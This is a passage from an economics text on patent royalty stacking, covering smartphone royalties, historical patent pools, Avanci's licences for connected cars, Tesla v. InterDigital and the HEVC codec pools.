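A single patent owner would charge half the gap, or $557. The phone would then sell for $845, and royalties would make up 66 per cent of the price. With 130 owners, the total royalty would be 130/131 of the gap, or about $1,105. The phone would sell for $1,393, with royalties making up 79 per cent of the price, and people would buy only 11 million phones a year.

These percentages depend heavily on the slope of the line. The chapter's line implies that a 1 per cent price rise loses only about 0.27 per cent of sales. If it lost 2 per cent instead, the same steps would give a yield of 35 per cent with 130 owners and 22 per cent with one, so the theory doesn't necessarily predict a yield as high as 80 per cent. But the measured yield is only a tenth of the 35 per cent figure, and far below what one monopolist would charge.

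### Why owners collect so little

Announced royalty rates are opening bids in licence negotiations. The judge in a 2017 case between the manufacturer TCL and Ericsson expected them to be artificially high, because an owner can hardly ask later for more than it has announced. Samsung once demanded 2.4 per cent of the iPhone's price from Apple, then told an American trade tribunal that companies do not sign licences at such rates. Nortel announced a rate of 1 per cent for its LTE patents and seems never to have earned anything from them. Patent pools also collect less than their list fees imply. Sidak multiplied the list fees of three cellular pools by the number of phones sold and got $2.1 billion for 2014, a figure he considered too high. Galetovic and colleagues found that all the pools they could trace, including those for audio and video, together collected $466 million in 2016.

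Large manufacturers mostly trade patent licences with each other. Mallinson (2019) describes many of these licences as largely barter, with little or no cash. Galetovic and colleagues leave the value of royalty-free swaps out of the yield because such swaps add nothing to the royalty stack. Including it would not raise the yield much, since Sidak's estimate for the large manufacturers is about 1 per cent of phone sales.

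Many patent owners never ask for royalties. In IAM's *The smartphone royalty stack* (2022), an interview in a patent trade magazine, Mallinson explained that some hold patents only to defend themselves and have no licensing programme. Some standards are also royalty-free by design. Armstrong and colleagues describe the USB agreement, under which each signatory must license its patents needed for USB to the others without charge and gets theirs on the same terms. The main web and email standards carry no royalties either.

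Owners who do ask have limited means of forcing a manufacturer to pay. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, an American patent owner who wants an injunction must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. An SEP owner has difficulty showing that money would be inadequate, because its FRAND promise was a promise to accept money. In 2012 a federal judge saw no justification for an injunction against Apple over one of Motorola's SEPs unless Apple refused to pay a FRAND royalty. In 2013 the US Trade Representative overturned an import ban that Samsung had won against Apple. Lawsuits are also risky for owners. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of 58 SEPs that InterDigital, Motorola and Samsung asserted in court around the world. Courts found only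 seven of them both valid and infringed.

It is hard to say how much the limits on injunctions matter. The yield series begins in 2007, after *eBay*, so it cannot show any drop that *eBay* caused. The series does cover the rulings of 2012 and 2013, and the yield barely moved. Galetovic and Gupta also cite a study of innovation after *eBay*. If hold-up had been slowing industries that rely on SEPs, innovation in those industries should have sped up relative to others, but it did not.

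Patent owners and manufacturers also negotiate with each other repeatedly, because licences expire and the same firms have to agree new ones. When LTE arrived, phones still had to work on older networks, so owners could have charged separately for each generation. Manufacturers appear to have refused to pay the new rates on top of the old ones, and Qualcomm promised that a phone with several standards would cost no more to license than a 3G phone. Bargaining of this kind, as in Spulber's model, would help explain why the yield stayed between 3 and 3.5 per cent from 2009 to 2016 while smartphones took over the market.

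### What the average leaves out

A manufacturer must own patents before it can swap them. Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki (2016), in *A New Dataset on Mobile Phone Patent License Royalties*, acknowledge that the yield omits the cost of buying patents for defence and the income that firms give up in cross-licences. It also omits subscriptions to companies that buy threatening patents on their members' behalf. They answer that these are fixed costs, which do not affect the price of the next phone. But like lump-sum royalties, fixed costs can keep a small firm out of the market. Lawsuits can do the same. Between 2009 and 2013, BlackBerry faced 101 suits from patent owners that made no products, or about 20 a year.

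New manufacturers may also pay far more than the average in cash. Suppose half of all phones, by value, come from firms whose cross-licences hold their royalties to 1 per cent. An average of 3.4 per cent then means everyone else pays 5.8 per cent. Galetovic and colleagues accept that firms without large patent portfolios have higher costs, though they regard this as a separate question from stacking. Higher costs matter a great deal to a firm with thin margins, and most phone makers had thin margins or none in 2012, when Apple and Samsung earned almost all of the industry's profits. Even so, the growth to 43 manufacturers suggests that patents did not close the market to new firms.

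Critics of the industry also point to "privateering", in which a manufacturer hands patents to a specialist that enforces them. Nokia announced a rate of 1.5 per cent for its LTE patents and then transferred many of them to other companies, each of which could charge separately. According to Stout's *2022 SEP Privateer Report* (2022), the median privateer asks about 15 times as much per patent family as other owners do. These are also asking rates, and Galetovic and colleagues found that firms whose business is asserting patents collected only a small part of total royalties.

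The more basic objection is that a low yield does not measure how many phones people would have bought without royalties. On the chapter's demand line, removing the $10 would have raised sales in 2016 by 13 million phones, or less than 1 per cent. With buyers as sensitive to price as in the second calculation, the increase would have been about 95 million, or nearly 7 per cent. Both figures assume that the technology would have been as good without the royalties, which help to pay for its development.

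Average royalty rates also conceal differences between cheap and expensive phones. Qualcomm's *Examples of royalties for smartphone price points* shows that the company charges a percentage of the phone's price only up to a limit. At list rates, the royalty is $3.25 on a $100 phone (3.25 per cent), $16.25 on a $500 phone and still $16.25 on a $1,000 phone (1.6 per cent). The cheap phones that poorer buyers choose therefore carry the higher rate.

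### Later figures and the European proposal

Smartphone royalties have not stacked up as critics feared. *Cellular SEP Royalties and 5G*, which covers 2007 to 2021, still puts the royalty yield at 3 to 3.5 per cent. Mallinson told IAM that the combined licensing revenue of Qualcomm, Nokia, Ericsson and InterDigital fell below $10 billion in 2020, or less than 2 per cent of handset sales, and that the percentage fell again in 2021. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because Ericsson charges a fixed sum per 5G phone and InterDigital caps its royalty. The percentage therefore falls when phones become more expensive, even if patent owners collect the same amount per phone.

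In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a way to estimate total royalties before disputes arose. Its draft regulation would have created a register of SEPs at the EU's intellectual property office and had a sample of them checked to see whether they were really essential. Owners could have announced a joint total for a standard, and owners or manufacturers could have asked a panel of experts for a nonbinding opinion on what the total should be. An agreed total would have worked much like a pool's single price.

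The European Parliament backed an amended version in February 2024, but the member states could not agree on a position. A year later the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later in 2025. That November the Parliament voted to challenge the withdrawal in the EU's Court of Justice.

*Aggregate royalty for cellular SEPs in recent court decisions* (Soboleva and Hayes, 2026) compares five major court rulings on FRAND terms. Most of them implied a total between $3 and $16 per device for all the SEPs in a cellular standard, with an average of $9.25. This average is close to the $9.60 per smartphone that owners of all kinds of phone patents collected in 2016, and less than a tenth of the total Armstrong and colleagues got by adding up royalty demands.

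## Patent pools for sewing machines, aircraft and connected cars

Courts and regulators have tried to determine how much the owners of phone patents should collect in total. Owners can also set the total themselves by forming a patent pool, which leaves everybody better off in Cournot's model. Patent pools date back to the 1850s, and their results have been less favorable than in the model.

### The sewing machine pool

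By the early 1850s nobody could make a good sewing machine without infringing several patents. Elias Howe had patented a lockstitch machine in 1846, and other inventors held patents on ways of feeding the cloth under the needle. Howe sued I. M. Singer and other manufacturers, won, and asked for a royalty of $25 a machine. The manufacturers also sued one another. In 1856 Howe and three manufacturers, Singer, Wheeler & Wilson and Grover & Baker, put their patents into a pool called the Sewing Machine Combination. Outside firms could license all the patents for $15 a machine, which the pool cut to $7 in 1860. The pool lasted until 1877, when its last important patent expired.

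The pool ended the lawsuits among its members and licensed all the patents for less than Howe alone had been asking. Singer's yearly sales rose from under 3,000 machines to more than 250,000 while the pool existed, though they might have boomed anyway, as phone sales did.

Invention did less well under the sewing machine pool. Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that the pool appears to have discouraged patenting, especially by its own members. Patenting may have fallen only because firms no longer needed patents to use against rivals, so Lampe and Moser also measured how many stitches the machines made per minute. Speeds improved more slowly once the pool began, and faster progress resumed only after it dissolved.

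Outside firms patented less as well. The pool set aside part of each licence fee to pay for lawsuits against infringers, so an outsider with a better lockstitch machine faced a well-funded opponent. In later work, the same two economists found that inventors turned instead to chain-stitch machines, an inferior substitute whose seams unravel more easily.

This evidence comes from one industry, and the pool dissolved because its patents had run out, so the recovery after 1877 may owe as much to the end of the patents as to the end of the pool. A second paper with the same main title (2012) therefore covered 20 American industries in which firms formed pools during the New Deal, when the government was unusually tolerant of them. Patenting fell by 16 per cent after a pool formed. The decline came mainly from fields where competitors had pooled patents on substitute technologies, as theory would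 lead one to expect.

### Telling good pools from bad ones

Pools of complementary patents lower prices, while pools of substitutes can raise them. To apply this rule, a regulator has to know which kind of pool it is looking at, which is hard when a pool contains thousands of patents. In *Efficient Patent Pools*, Lerner and Tirole (2004) showed that the regulator can learn a good deal by checking whether members remain free to license their patents separately.

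In the straight-line model, two owners of complementary rights charge a total of 0.67 if they license separately and 0.50 if they form a pool. If the pool lets them license separately as well, customers still pay 0.50, because they need both rights and buying them separately would cost more.

Now suppose that the two owners have rival gearbox patents that are equally good. Competition pushes the royalty towards zero, so a pool that charges 0.50 would be very profitable. But if each member can still license its own patent, one of them can offer it at 0.45 and take all the customers. The other then offers 0.40, and the undercutting continues until the royalty is back near zero. A pool of substitutes therefore raises prices only if its members agree not to license separately. When an authority requires pools to allow separate licensing, it makes harmful pools unprofitable without hurting beneficial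 ones.

Actual pools seem to follow this logic. *The Design of Patent Pools* (Lerner, Strojwas and Tirole, 2005) examined the terms of 63 pools and found that pools of complementary patents were more likely to allow separate licensing.

The rule has limits. Lerner and Tirole warned in a later policy paper against thinking only of perfect complements and perfect substitutes. Gallini points out that even a pool of complements can soften competition if its members also sell products that compete with its customers' products, since members gain when their rivals' costs rise. Members also have less reason to challenge each other's weak patents, so customers may keep paying for patents that a court would have struck down. The rule also considers only prices, so a pool can satisfy it and still weaken the incentive to invent, as people later said the aircraft pool did.

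### Aircraft in 1917

Orville and Wilbur Wright kept their aircraft level by twisting the wings in opposite directions. Their patent, issued in 1906, claimed any system that moved the outer edges of the wings in this way (Bittlingmayer 1988, *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*). Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps instead, as did everyone else by 1915. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909, and Orville won in 1914, after Wilbur had died. Curtiss hired a lawyer who had defended Henry Ford against a similar claim to the automobile. On the lawyer's advice, Curtiss slightly changed how the flaps worked, which forced the Wright company to start its lawsuit again.

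In the standard account, the patent dispute stalled American aviation just as the country needed aircraft for the First World War. Wright-Martin, which then owned the Wright patent, demanded $1,000 per aircraft, got it from some manufacturers and threatened to sue the rest. Some firms hesitated to accept government contracts. In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement, and after the United States entered the war in April, a government advisory committee proposed a patent pool. Wright-Martin held out for high royalties until Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take over the patents.

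Manufacturers who joined the pool licensed each other all their patents on aircraft structures, but not those on engines or instruments. They paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association that ran the pool. Neither Wright-Martin nor Curtiss could collect more than a total of $2 million. Other patents carried no royalty unless three arbitrators decided that a new one was a striking advance. Between 1929 and 1935, members submitted 159 patents to the arbitrators, who refused payment for 87 and awarded it for 51.

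The pool's fee for all its patents was a fifth of what Wright-Martin had been asking for a single patent. After public complaints about an "aircraft trust", the pool halved the fee.

#### Was there anything to fix?

Katznelson and Howells reject the standard account in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015), arguing that manufacturers faced no patent barrier before 1917 and that government officials invented one to persuade Congress to threaten the patent owners. The government was by far the largest buyer of aircraft and wanted to pay less for them. In *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), a summary for Oxford University Press, they add that the Wrights licensed their patent early and widely, and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after winning in court. Curtiss's company was meanwhile becoming the largest in the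 industry.

Aircraft production, patents and investment were all rising in the years before 1917, according to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, a summary of the evidence published on a website about the Wright brothers. The 5 per cent royalty that Wright-Martin wanted was not unusually high. European manufacturers typically paid more for aircraft patents, and the American military was paying 18 per cent on machine guns.

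Patent Progress published a reply, *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), by a former patent counsel to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for technology companies that often have to defend themselves against patent owners. He found a *New York Times* report from December 1916 that independently confirmed the officials' account of Wright-Martin's terms. The company wanted 5 per cent of revenue, with a minimum of $10,000 a year, and its president said that firms unable to pay that could not make good aeroplanes. A trade journal called the terms practically prohibitive for most American manufacturers.

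The $10,000 minimum mattered most, because any firm with sales below $200,000 would have paid more than the 5 per cent rate. A firm that sold $50,000 worth of aircraft would have owed 20 per cent. The demand was therefore a real threat, particularly to small manufacturers. But Wright-Martin made it only four months before the United States entered the war, so it cannot explain why America had already fallen behind. The aviation historian Tom Crouch, quoted by Conversable Economist in *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), says it is "beyond doubt" that the country had fallen behind.

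Katznelson and Howells probably have the stronger case about the years before 1917, although rising output doesn't prove it. Manufacturers were expanding in the hope of war orders, and they might have expanded faster without the lawsuits. Only two patent owners mattered, so this was hardly an anticommons, and since one of them caused most of the alarm, it looks more like hold-up than royalty stacking. The royalty fell because the government, the owners' main customer, could have taken the patents away, not for the reason that Cournot gave.

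#### Did the pool slow invention?

Katznelson and Howells hypothesize that such low royalties discouraged inventors. Patenting declined after the pool began, and aircraft sales hardly grew for a decade. But the end of the war is an obvious alternative explanation. By 1920 American manufacturers were asking the government for protection from cheap European aircraft left over from the fighting.

The Justice Department made a similar charge in 1972, when it sued the association for reducing competition in research, and a settlement ended the pool in 1975. Bittlingmayer doubts that the pool could have done much damage, because its members competed fiercely. Douglas's share of the aircraft in American airline fleets rose from zero in 1932 to 93 per cent in 1944, then fell to 27 per cent in 1965. The pool also covered only about 8 per cent of the new aerospace patents granted between 1968 and 1972.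 These figures don't measure how much more its members would have invented if they could have kept the results to themselves, but airliners did keep improving between 1917 and 1975.

### One price for a connected car

Connected cars are a much better test of whether a pool can solve the problem of an anticommons. A car that connects to a mobile network uses the same standards as a phone, so its maker needs licences from many of the same patent owners. Avanci, an American company that owns none of the patents, sells carmakers a single licence at a fixed price per vehicle. It calls itself a platform, but it works like a pool.

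The 4G licence, introduced in 2016, costs $20 per vehicle. The 5G licence, launched in 2023, costs $32, or $29 for carmakers who sign before they sell their first 5G vehicle. Both licences also cover the older standards, and the carmaker pays once for the life of the vehicle. A licence for a vehicle that uses the network only for emergency calls costs $3. Avanci estimates that its licensors hold around 90 per cent of the world's 4G and 5G SEPs.

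Avanci's 5G programme saves transaction costs by reducing the number of agreements needed. The programme included 89 patent owners and 86 car brands when the UK Supreme Court considered it in 2026, which Richter (2026) reports as the equivalent of more than 7,500 separate licences. If each owner and each brand signs once with Avanci instead, 175 agreements are enough.

Many carmakers have taken Avanci's licences. When the 5G licence launched, *Patent platform Avanci launches single licence as carmakers gear up* (The Global Legal Post, 2023) reported more than 80 brands and 130 million vehicles under the 4G programme. Avanci now reports more than 175 brands and 325 million vehicles across both programmes, and 20 agreements with Chinese carmakers. Some carmakers signed only after a dispute, including Mercedes-Benz, the first to take the 5G licence, which had resisted the 4G rates in a prominent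 court battle with Nokia (IPWatchdog, *Avanci’s new 5G Vehicle Program*, 2023).

Avanci formally passes Lerner and Tirole's test, since its licensors remain free to make their own deals. At least one of them, Qualcomm, does so on a large scale. It charges carmakers $5 per vehicle for its own SEPs and has signed more than 50 such agreements for 5G. A carmaker with a Qualcomm license need not pay twice, because Avanci can credit it with the share that Qualcomm would have received.

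#### What carmakers object to

They complain mainly about the price and about being unable to negotiate it. Avanci charges the same regardless of the car's price or where the carmaker sells it, and presents this as fair to everyone. It also doesn't publish a list of the patents it licenses, because it says there are tens of thousands and the list would always be out of date.

The $32 royalty is 0.08 per cent of the price of a $40,000 car, far too little to affect how many people buy one. It is about 5 per cent of carmakers' revenue from connectivity, which studies cited in a US Department of Justice letter about the 5G programme put at $593 per vehicle worldwide. But it is more than three times the average of $9.25 that recent court rulings implied for all the cellular SEPs in a phone or similar device. Some of the difference could be reasonable, because a car may stay on the road for fifteen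 years and a phone may last three.

Qualcomm collected over half of all phone royalties in 2016, but the $5 it charges separately for a car is only 16 per cent of Avanci's price. If its patents are even roughly as important in cars as in phones, the other owners are doing far better through Avanci than they did by negotiating alone. That would make sense, because many phone patent owners never ask for royalties, while a pool asks on behalf of every member.

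This suggests a gap in the standard case for pools, because a pool of perfectly complementary patents can raise the total royalty when separate owners collect much less than Cournot's model predicts. The freedom to license separately also gives carmakers little protection if they would need dozens of licences to use it.

Carmakers have also objected that Avanci licenses only whole vehicles, because they traditionally expect their parts suppliers to deal with any patents on the parts. Avanci says that licensing the whole vehicle is simpler, particularly when it contains several communication units, and that the licence also protects the suppliers.

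### Tesla v. InterDigital

Tesla wants to sell 5G cars in Britain and considers $32 well above a FRAND price. In December 2023 it sued Avanci and InterDigital, a patent owner in the pool, in the English High Court. It asked the court to declare it entitled to a licence for the whole pool on FRAND terms and to set a lower price, and it undertook to accept whatever terms resulted.

But nobody had clearly promised such a licence. InterDigital had made a FRAND promise to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), but only about its own patents. Avanci, which sets the price, had made no promise, and it has authority to license the patents only as a package. The High Court threw out the claim over the pool, and the Court of Appeal agreed by a majority. The majority saw a pool licence as a voluntary commercial offer that the FRAND promise did not cover. The CCIA, which intervened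 in the case, argued in its written submission that patent owners could then escape the promise simply by licensing together.

On 27 July 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Tesla's appeal in *Tesla, Inc and another v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026). At this stage Tesla had to show only that its case had a real prospect of success and that an English court was the proper place to hear it, so the court did not decide whether $32 is too high or whether Tesla's reading of the promise is right.

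The court reasoned in three steps. First, each owner is bound by its promise, and nothing in the wording suggests that the promise lapses when two or more owners license through an agent. Second, if signing a separate licence with every owner is impractical, then perhaps only a licence for the whole pool at a FRAND price can count as FRAND. InterDigital does not have to license other owners' patents, but it chose to join the pool. Finally, a court can make a declaration about Avanci's price, even though Avanci itself promised nothing, because Avanci set that price.

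On jurisdiction, the court held that the claim was mainly about InterDigital's British patents, even though the licence would cover the world. It also found that the courts of Delaware, where both defendants are incorporated, would probably not set a royalty for foreign patents. According to Richter, this is the first time a court outside China has confirmed that it can set the price of a worldwide pool licence.

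The High Court must now set the price, and experience suggests that this is close to guesswork. In a dispute over what Apple should pay another patent owner, Optis, the trial judge arrived at $56.43 million and the Court of Appeal at $502 million, nearly nine times as much. On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court set aside both figures and sent the case back for a new calculation, as McDermott (2026) reports in *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*.

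A low price for the pool could also undo some of its benefits. The Supreme Court noted that owners are free to leave, and an owner who expects to collect more alone might well do so, for the same reason that the pool of nine was so fragile. Carmakers would then have to negotiate with that owner separately again. Judging by the phone figures, though, most owners probably couldn't collect more alone.

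### The same model for robots

Avanci's licence could already cover some robots. It applies to agricultural, construction and other industrial vehicles as well as cars, and the companies with 5G licences from Avanci include the excavator makers Komatsu and Kobelco. The maker of a driverless tractor with a 5G connection would presumably pay $32 for each one, as for any other tractor. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is not a vehicle, so its maker could not buy the licence. A warehouse robot that drives between shelves might qualify, depending on how Avanci interprets its contract.

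A robot maker that does not qualify would have to approach the owners one by one. In practice it would probably approach very few of them and wait to see who complained. That is cheap while the firm is small, but it leaves the firm open to hold-up once it has a successful product. Buying a ready-made 5G module may not solve the problem, because the price won't include a patent licence if patent owners license only finished products, as Avanci does with vehicles.

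A flat fee of $32 per robot would add about 0.1 per cent to the price of a $30,000 warehouse robot, but 3.2 per cent to the price of a $1,000 robot, about the same burden as all the patent royalties on a smartphone. Flat fees fall most heavily on cheap machines, which are the most likely to spread widely. Avanci's $3 price for emergency calls shows that a pool can charge less for products that use the network less, and there would be a good case for doing the same for a robot that sends only a few status messages a day.

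The robot would also need other licences. Avanci launched a separate platform for Wi-Fi patents in March 2026, and a robot that streams video may need licences to video compression patents, where the HEVC standard alone has several competing pools. The Shared AI License Foundation is trying to set up a collective licence for patents on AI models. Each pool sets its own price, so royalties can stack up across pools too. In the straight-line model, four pools of complementary patents would charge a total of 0.80, compared with 0.99 for 90 separate owners and 0.50 for a single owner. Pooling one standard at a time would therefore leave most of the excess over the single-owner price.

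## HEVC video: several pools for one standard

Owners of patents on the video standard High Efficiency Video Coding (HEVC, also called H.265) formed three competing patent pools, and some large owners joined none of them. Among the standards that phones, cars and televisions rely on, HEVC is the most plausible case of fragmented patent rights slowing a standard's spread.

HEVC is a codec, a method of compressing video and restoring it for viewing. Uncompressed 4K video at 30 frames a second takes about six billion bits a second, far more than most home connections can carry. An encoder shrinks it mainly by predicting each block of the picture from neighbouring blocks and earlier frames, then storing only the errors in the prediction. A decoder in the viewer's device reverses the process. HEVC dates from 2013 and produces files roughly half the size of those made with its predecessor, AVC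 (H.264). A television maker needs the decoder and a streaming service needs the encoder, so patent owners can ask both for royalties.

### From one pool to three

Earlier codecs had simpler licensing. *The Cost of Codecs* (2016), from the cable industry's research organisation CableLabs, describes how the licensing company MPEG LA gathered more than 600 patents from 27 companies into one pool for MPEG-2, a 1990s codec. A rival pool opened in 2004 for AVC, a later codec, but the two pools eventually merged.

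MPEG LA began collecting HEVC patents in 2012 and in September 2014 offered a licence covering the patents of 23 companies. A manufacturer paid nothing on its first 100,000 devices and $0.20 on each one after that, up to $25 million a year. Streaming services and broadcasters paid nothing for the video they sent out.

Other patent owners thought these terms were too low. In March 2015 Dolby, GE, Mitsubishi Electric, Philips and MediaTek announced a second pool, HEVC Advance. That July it asked for up to $2.60 a device in rich countries, thirteen times MPEG LA's fee. It also asked for 0.5 per cent of the revenue from video services that used HEVC, and it capped neither charge.

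After protests, HEVC Advance revised its terms in December 2015. According to The Broadcast Bridge's *To Deploy HEVC, Users Must Choose What Patent Pool To Dive Into*, the highest device fee fell to $2.03, and a company would pay at most $40 million a year for devices and $5 million for content. Video that viewers watched for free became exempt. Subscription services still owed a fee until March 2018, when the pool stopped charging for streaming and broadcasting.

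By then there was a third pool, Velos Media, which opened in March 2017 with patents from Ericsson, Panasonic, Qualcomm, Sharp and Sony. It said its patents represented about 40 per cent of the contributions adopted into the main parts of the standard, as reported in TV Technology's *Technicolor Signs on as Licensee of Velos Media’s HEVC Portfolio*. Its president told The Broadcast Bridge that its pricing "reduces uncertainty" and that it did not plan to publish its rates.

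In 2017 the maker of an expensive television could expect to pay up to $2.23 per set to the first two pools and an unknown amount, rumoured to be $1 to $2, to the third. Samsung was in both of the first two pools, so the maker risked paying twice for the same patents. Technicolor had left HEVC Advance in 2016 to license its patents alone, and Huawei, another large patent owner, belonged to no pool.

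### Waiting for a price

Many pay-television companies told The Broadcast Bridge that the three pools were a major reason they delayed using HEVC. The most detailed account comes from the unnamed general counsel of a global media company, in Managing IP's *Patent pool pricing doubts delayed HD video tech rollout says general counsel*. The company held back its 4K films until it knew whether it would have to pay and how much, and most of the major studios did the same. The lawyer said profit per subscriber was so thin that a fee of five cents instead of the expected one cent could ruin the business.

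Nobody has measured this delay, and media companies have an interest in blaming patent owners for it. The general counsel also said that Netflix had waited, but Jan Ozer, who covers streaming for the trade press, says that Netflix adopted HEVC in 2014.

Ozer's Streaming Learning Center essay *HEVC Licensing* rejects the view that HEVC failed and argues that it succeeded wherever it had a commercial use. Graphics chips with HEVC decoders appeared between 2015 and 2017, Apple added support to its phones and computers in 2017, and Amazon and Disney+ followed Netflix in using it. The essay puts support among smart televisions at 100 per cent by 2025, but that figure came from a chatbot and is not a measurement. The growing number of licensees also supports Ozer's argument. HEVC Advance had 45 when The Broadcast Bridge asked and more than 120 by the end of 2025.

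Ozer's best argument is that most of the smaller publishers that never adopted HEVC did not adopt the supposedly free alternatives either, although those compress video at least as well. These publishers probably stayed with AVC because every device could play it and they had no 4K films to sell. But licensing may have contributed to one of their difficulties, which was that Google's Chrome browser did not play HEVC until 2022. Chrome is free, so there is no sale price from which to pay a royalty on each copy.

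Both accounts can be right, because they concern different companies. Television makers paid the fees and sold 4K sets in large numbers. A fee of $2.03 is only 0.2 per cent of the price of a $1,000 television, and smartphones sold well with royalties of 3.4 per cent. Companies that distributed video hesitated because they had no total royalty figure they could use for planning.

Uncertainty about a royalty can delay a technology even when the expected royalty is affordable. Suppose HEVC would save a streaming service four cents per subscriber each month in delivery costs, and the royalty is equally likely to be the general counsel's one cent or five cents. The service cannot easily go back once it has converted its library. If it adopts HEVC now, it gains one cent a month on average. If it waits a year to learn the rate and adopts HEVC only if the royalty is one cent, it gains nothing in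 the first year but averages 1.5 cents a month after that. Over ten years, waiting earns about a third more. If the royalty were known to be three cents, the average of the two, the service would adopt HEVC immediately.

### Building a substitute

In 2015 Google, Cisco, Amazon, Netflix, Intel, Microsoft and Mozilla founded the Alliance for Open Media to develop a codec that anyone could use without paying. CableLabs attributes the alliance's founding at least partly to HEVC Advance's prices. Google, Cisco and Mozilla already had experimental codecs and wanted to combine the best parts. The result, AV1, came out in 2018.

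The founders' size made this possible. Under HEVC Advance's original terms, a service with $10 billion a year in HEVC revenue would have owed $50 million a year, enough to employ many engineers. A service with $10 million would have owed $50,000 and could only pay, wait or stay with AVC. The founders also made browsers and chips, so they could put the new codec in front of viewers without asking anyone else.

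AV1 helped even companies that never used it. Managing IP reports that some in the industry credited AV1 with pushing HEVC Advance to cut its fees, as one would expect from a competing standard.

Members of the Alliance agreed to license their AV1 patents for free, but companies that never joined made no such promise. Qualcomm (2022) stated that AV1 uses its patents and that it had not accepted the Alliance's terms. The licensing company Sisvel opened a pool for AV1 patents in 2019, and Avanci included AV1 in a video pool in 2023. Access Advance, which runs HEVC Advance, did the same in 2025. In August 2026 Access Advance (2026) began exploring a further pool for devices that use AV1 or its successor, AV2.

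The 2025 pool also brought back fees for streaming. It covers HEVC, AV1 and two other codecs, and a service can owe up to roughly $63 million a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Avanci's published rates for its video pool are 1.6 to 2 per cent of revenue, or $0.12 to $0.15 per user per month, well above the 0.5 per cent that caused the protests in 2015. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios and Netflix, complained about Access Advance's prices in a submission to the UK Supreme Court in Tesla's case against InterDigital. It pointed out that HEVC Advance had promised in 2018 to "no longer license nor seek royalty fees" for streaming in HEVC. HEVC Advance still charges nothing for streaming, since Access Advance sells that licence through the separate 2025 pool, but a service that adopted HEVC because of the promise now faces a bill. Some large companies have agreed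 to pay, including Alibaba and Meta, according to Telecompaper's *Meta takes up licence for Access Advance VDP patent pool*.

### One administrator, two licences

The device pools have meanwhile consolidated. Streaming Media's *Balance of Power Shifts Among HEVC Patent Pools* reported that Huawei and LG had joined HEVC Advance. Velos closed its pool. MPEG LA became part of Via Licensing Alliance in 2023. In December 2025 Access Advance (2025) announced that it had acquired Via's HEVC pool, and described the result as a "one-stop shop". Ritti (2025) suggested in *Combined Access Advance, Via LA codec pools could fend off AV1 threat* that the acquisition might also help HEVC compete with AV1, its free rival.

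A manufacturer can now deal with one company but still needs two licences, because Access Advance runs the acquired pool separately as VCL Advance. About 25 of that pool's patent owners, including Apple and the BBC, have no patents in HEVC Advance, according to ip fray's *Vote to replace Access Advance with Sisvel as VCL HEVC/VVC pool administrator* (2026). Some of the owners tried to move the pool to a different administrator, but more than two thirds voted against the move.

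The table adds up the two pools' rates for sales in rich countries. The HEVC Advance rates come from Access Advance's *HEVC Advance Program Overview* (2026) and apply to companies that signed in or after July 2026, comply with all the terms and display the pool's logo. The other pool's rates come from VCL Advance's *HEVC/VVC License Fees* and apply only after the first 100,000 units a year.

| Device | HEVC Advance | VCL Advance | Total |
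|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, tablet or laptop | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.80 |
| Desktop PC, game console or camera over $80 | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.30 |
| 4K television over $600 | $1.50 | $0.30 | $1.80 |

A firm that sells 20 million laptops a year at these rates would owe about $16 million. Access Advance's policy on duplicate royalties can lower the total for firms that would otherwise pay twice for patents in both pools. Firms that signed earlier also owe less. A laptop maker that signed in time pays HEVC Advance $0.40 a laptop, but the pool's members raised their prices by 25 per cent for latecomers. Waiting for a clearer price had made sense in 2015, but the increase made it expensive. The members first set the deadline at the end of 2025, then extended it to 30 June 2026 (Access Advance, *Provides New Licensees the Opportunity to Join at Current Royalty Rates*, 2026). Access Advance (2026) reported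 that 28 companies signed in the first half of that year.

#### The risk of lawsuits

Even with both licences, a manufacturer can still face claims from other owners of HEVC patents. *Velos Ends Patent Pool for HEVC, Simplifying Video Codec Licensing* welcomed the closure of the Velos pool as the removal of a barrier, but the patents remained in force. According to Unified Patents, an organisation that challenges such patents, at least one went to Qualcomm and others turned up in Avanci's video pool. When a pool closes and its members do not join another, a manufacturer has more owners to deal with.

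A manufacturer with a licence from only one pool can still be sued by patent owners in the other. Bonner, Lucas and Yin's *HEVC Advance patent pool* lists Nokia among HEVC Advance's patent owners. In 2025 Nokia sued the computer makers Acer and ASUS and the television maker Hisense in several countries over video patents. Acer and ASUS are on VCL Advance's list of licensees, but that licence did not protect them from Nokia's claims because Nokia is not one of that pool's patent owners. Hisense settled. In January 2026 German courts granted injunctions against Acer and ASUS, which had to suspend sales in Germany. Losing all sales in Germany could easily cost a computer maker more than the pools' fees.

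Huawei, which also belongs to HEVC Advance, sued Disney in January 2026 and Meta in March, both over patents in the pool. Meta's agreement with Access Advance, which became public in July, covers the HEVC pool as well as the streaming one.

Streaming services have also faced claims from single patent owners. InterDigital sued Disney in February 2025 over patents on AVC and HEVC (Van der Sar, 2025, *Hollywood Warns*). According to reports in the summer of 2026, Disney had withdrawn 4K video with high dynamic range (brighter highlights and deeper shadows) in 11 European countries after a patent defeat. Ozer (2026), in *Codec Wars Get Real*, expected the dispute to end in a licence. If so, viewers lost the feature because of hold-up by one owner, and a lower combined fee from the pools would not have prevented that.

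### The decoders that HP and Dell switched off

HP and Dell have disabled HEVC decoding on some of their laptops, even though the chips support it. Tom's Hardware's *Dell and HP disable hardware H.265 decoding on select PCs* lists HP's 600 and 400 Series G11 and 200 Series G9 business laptops, and Dell's standard and base models. Dell leaves decoding enabled on machines with a built-in 4K display, a separate graphics card, Dolby Vision or Blu-ray software.

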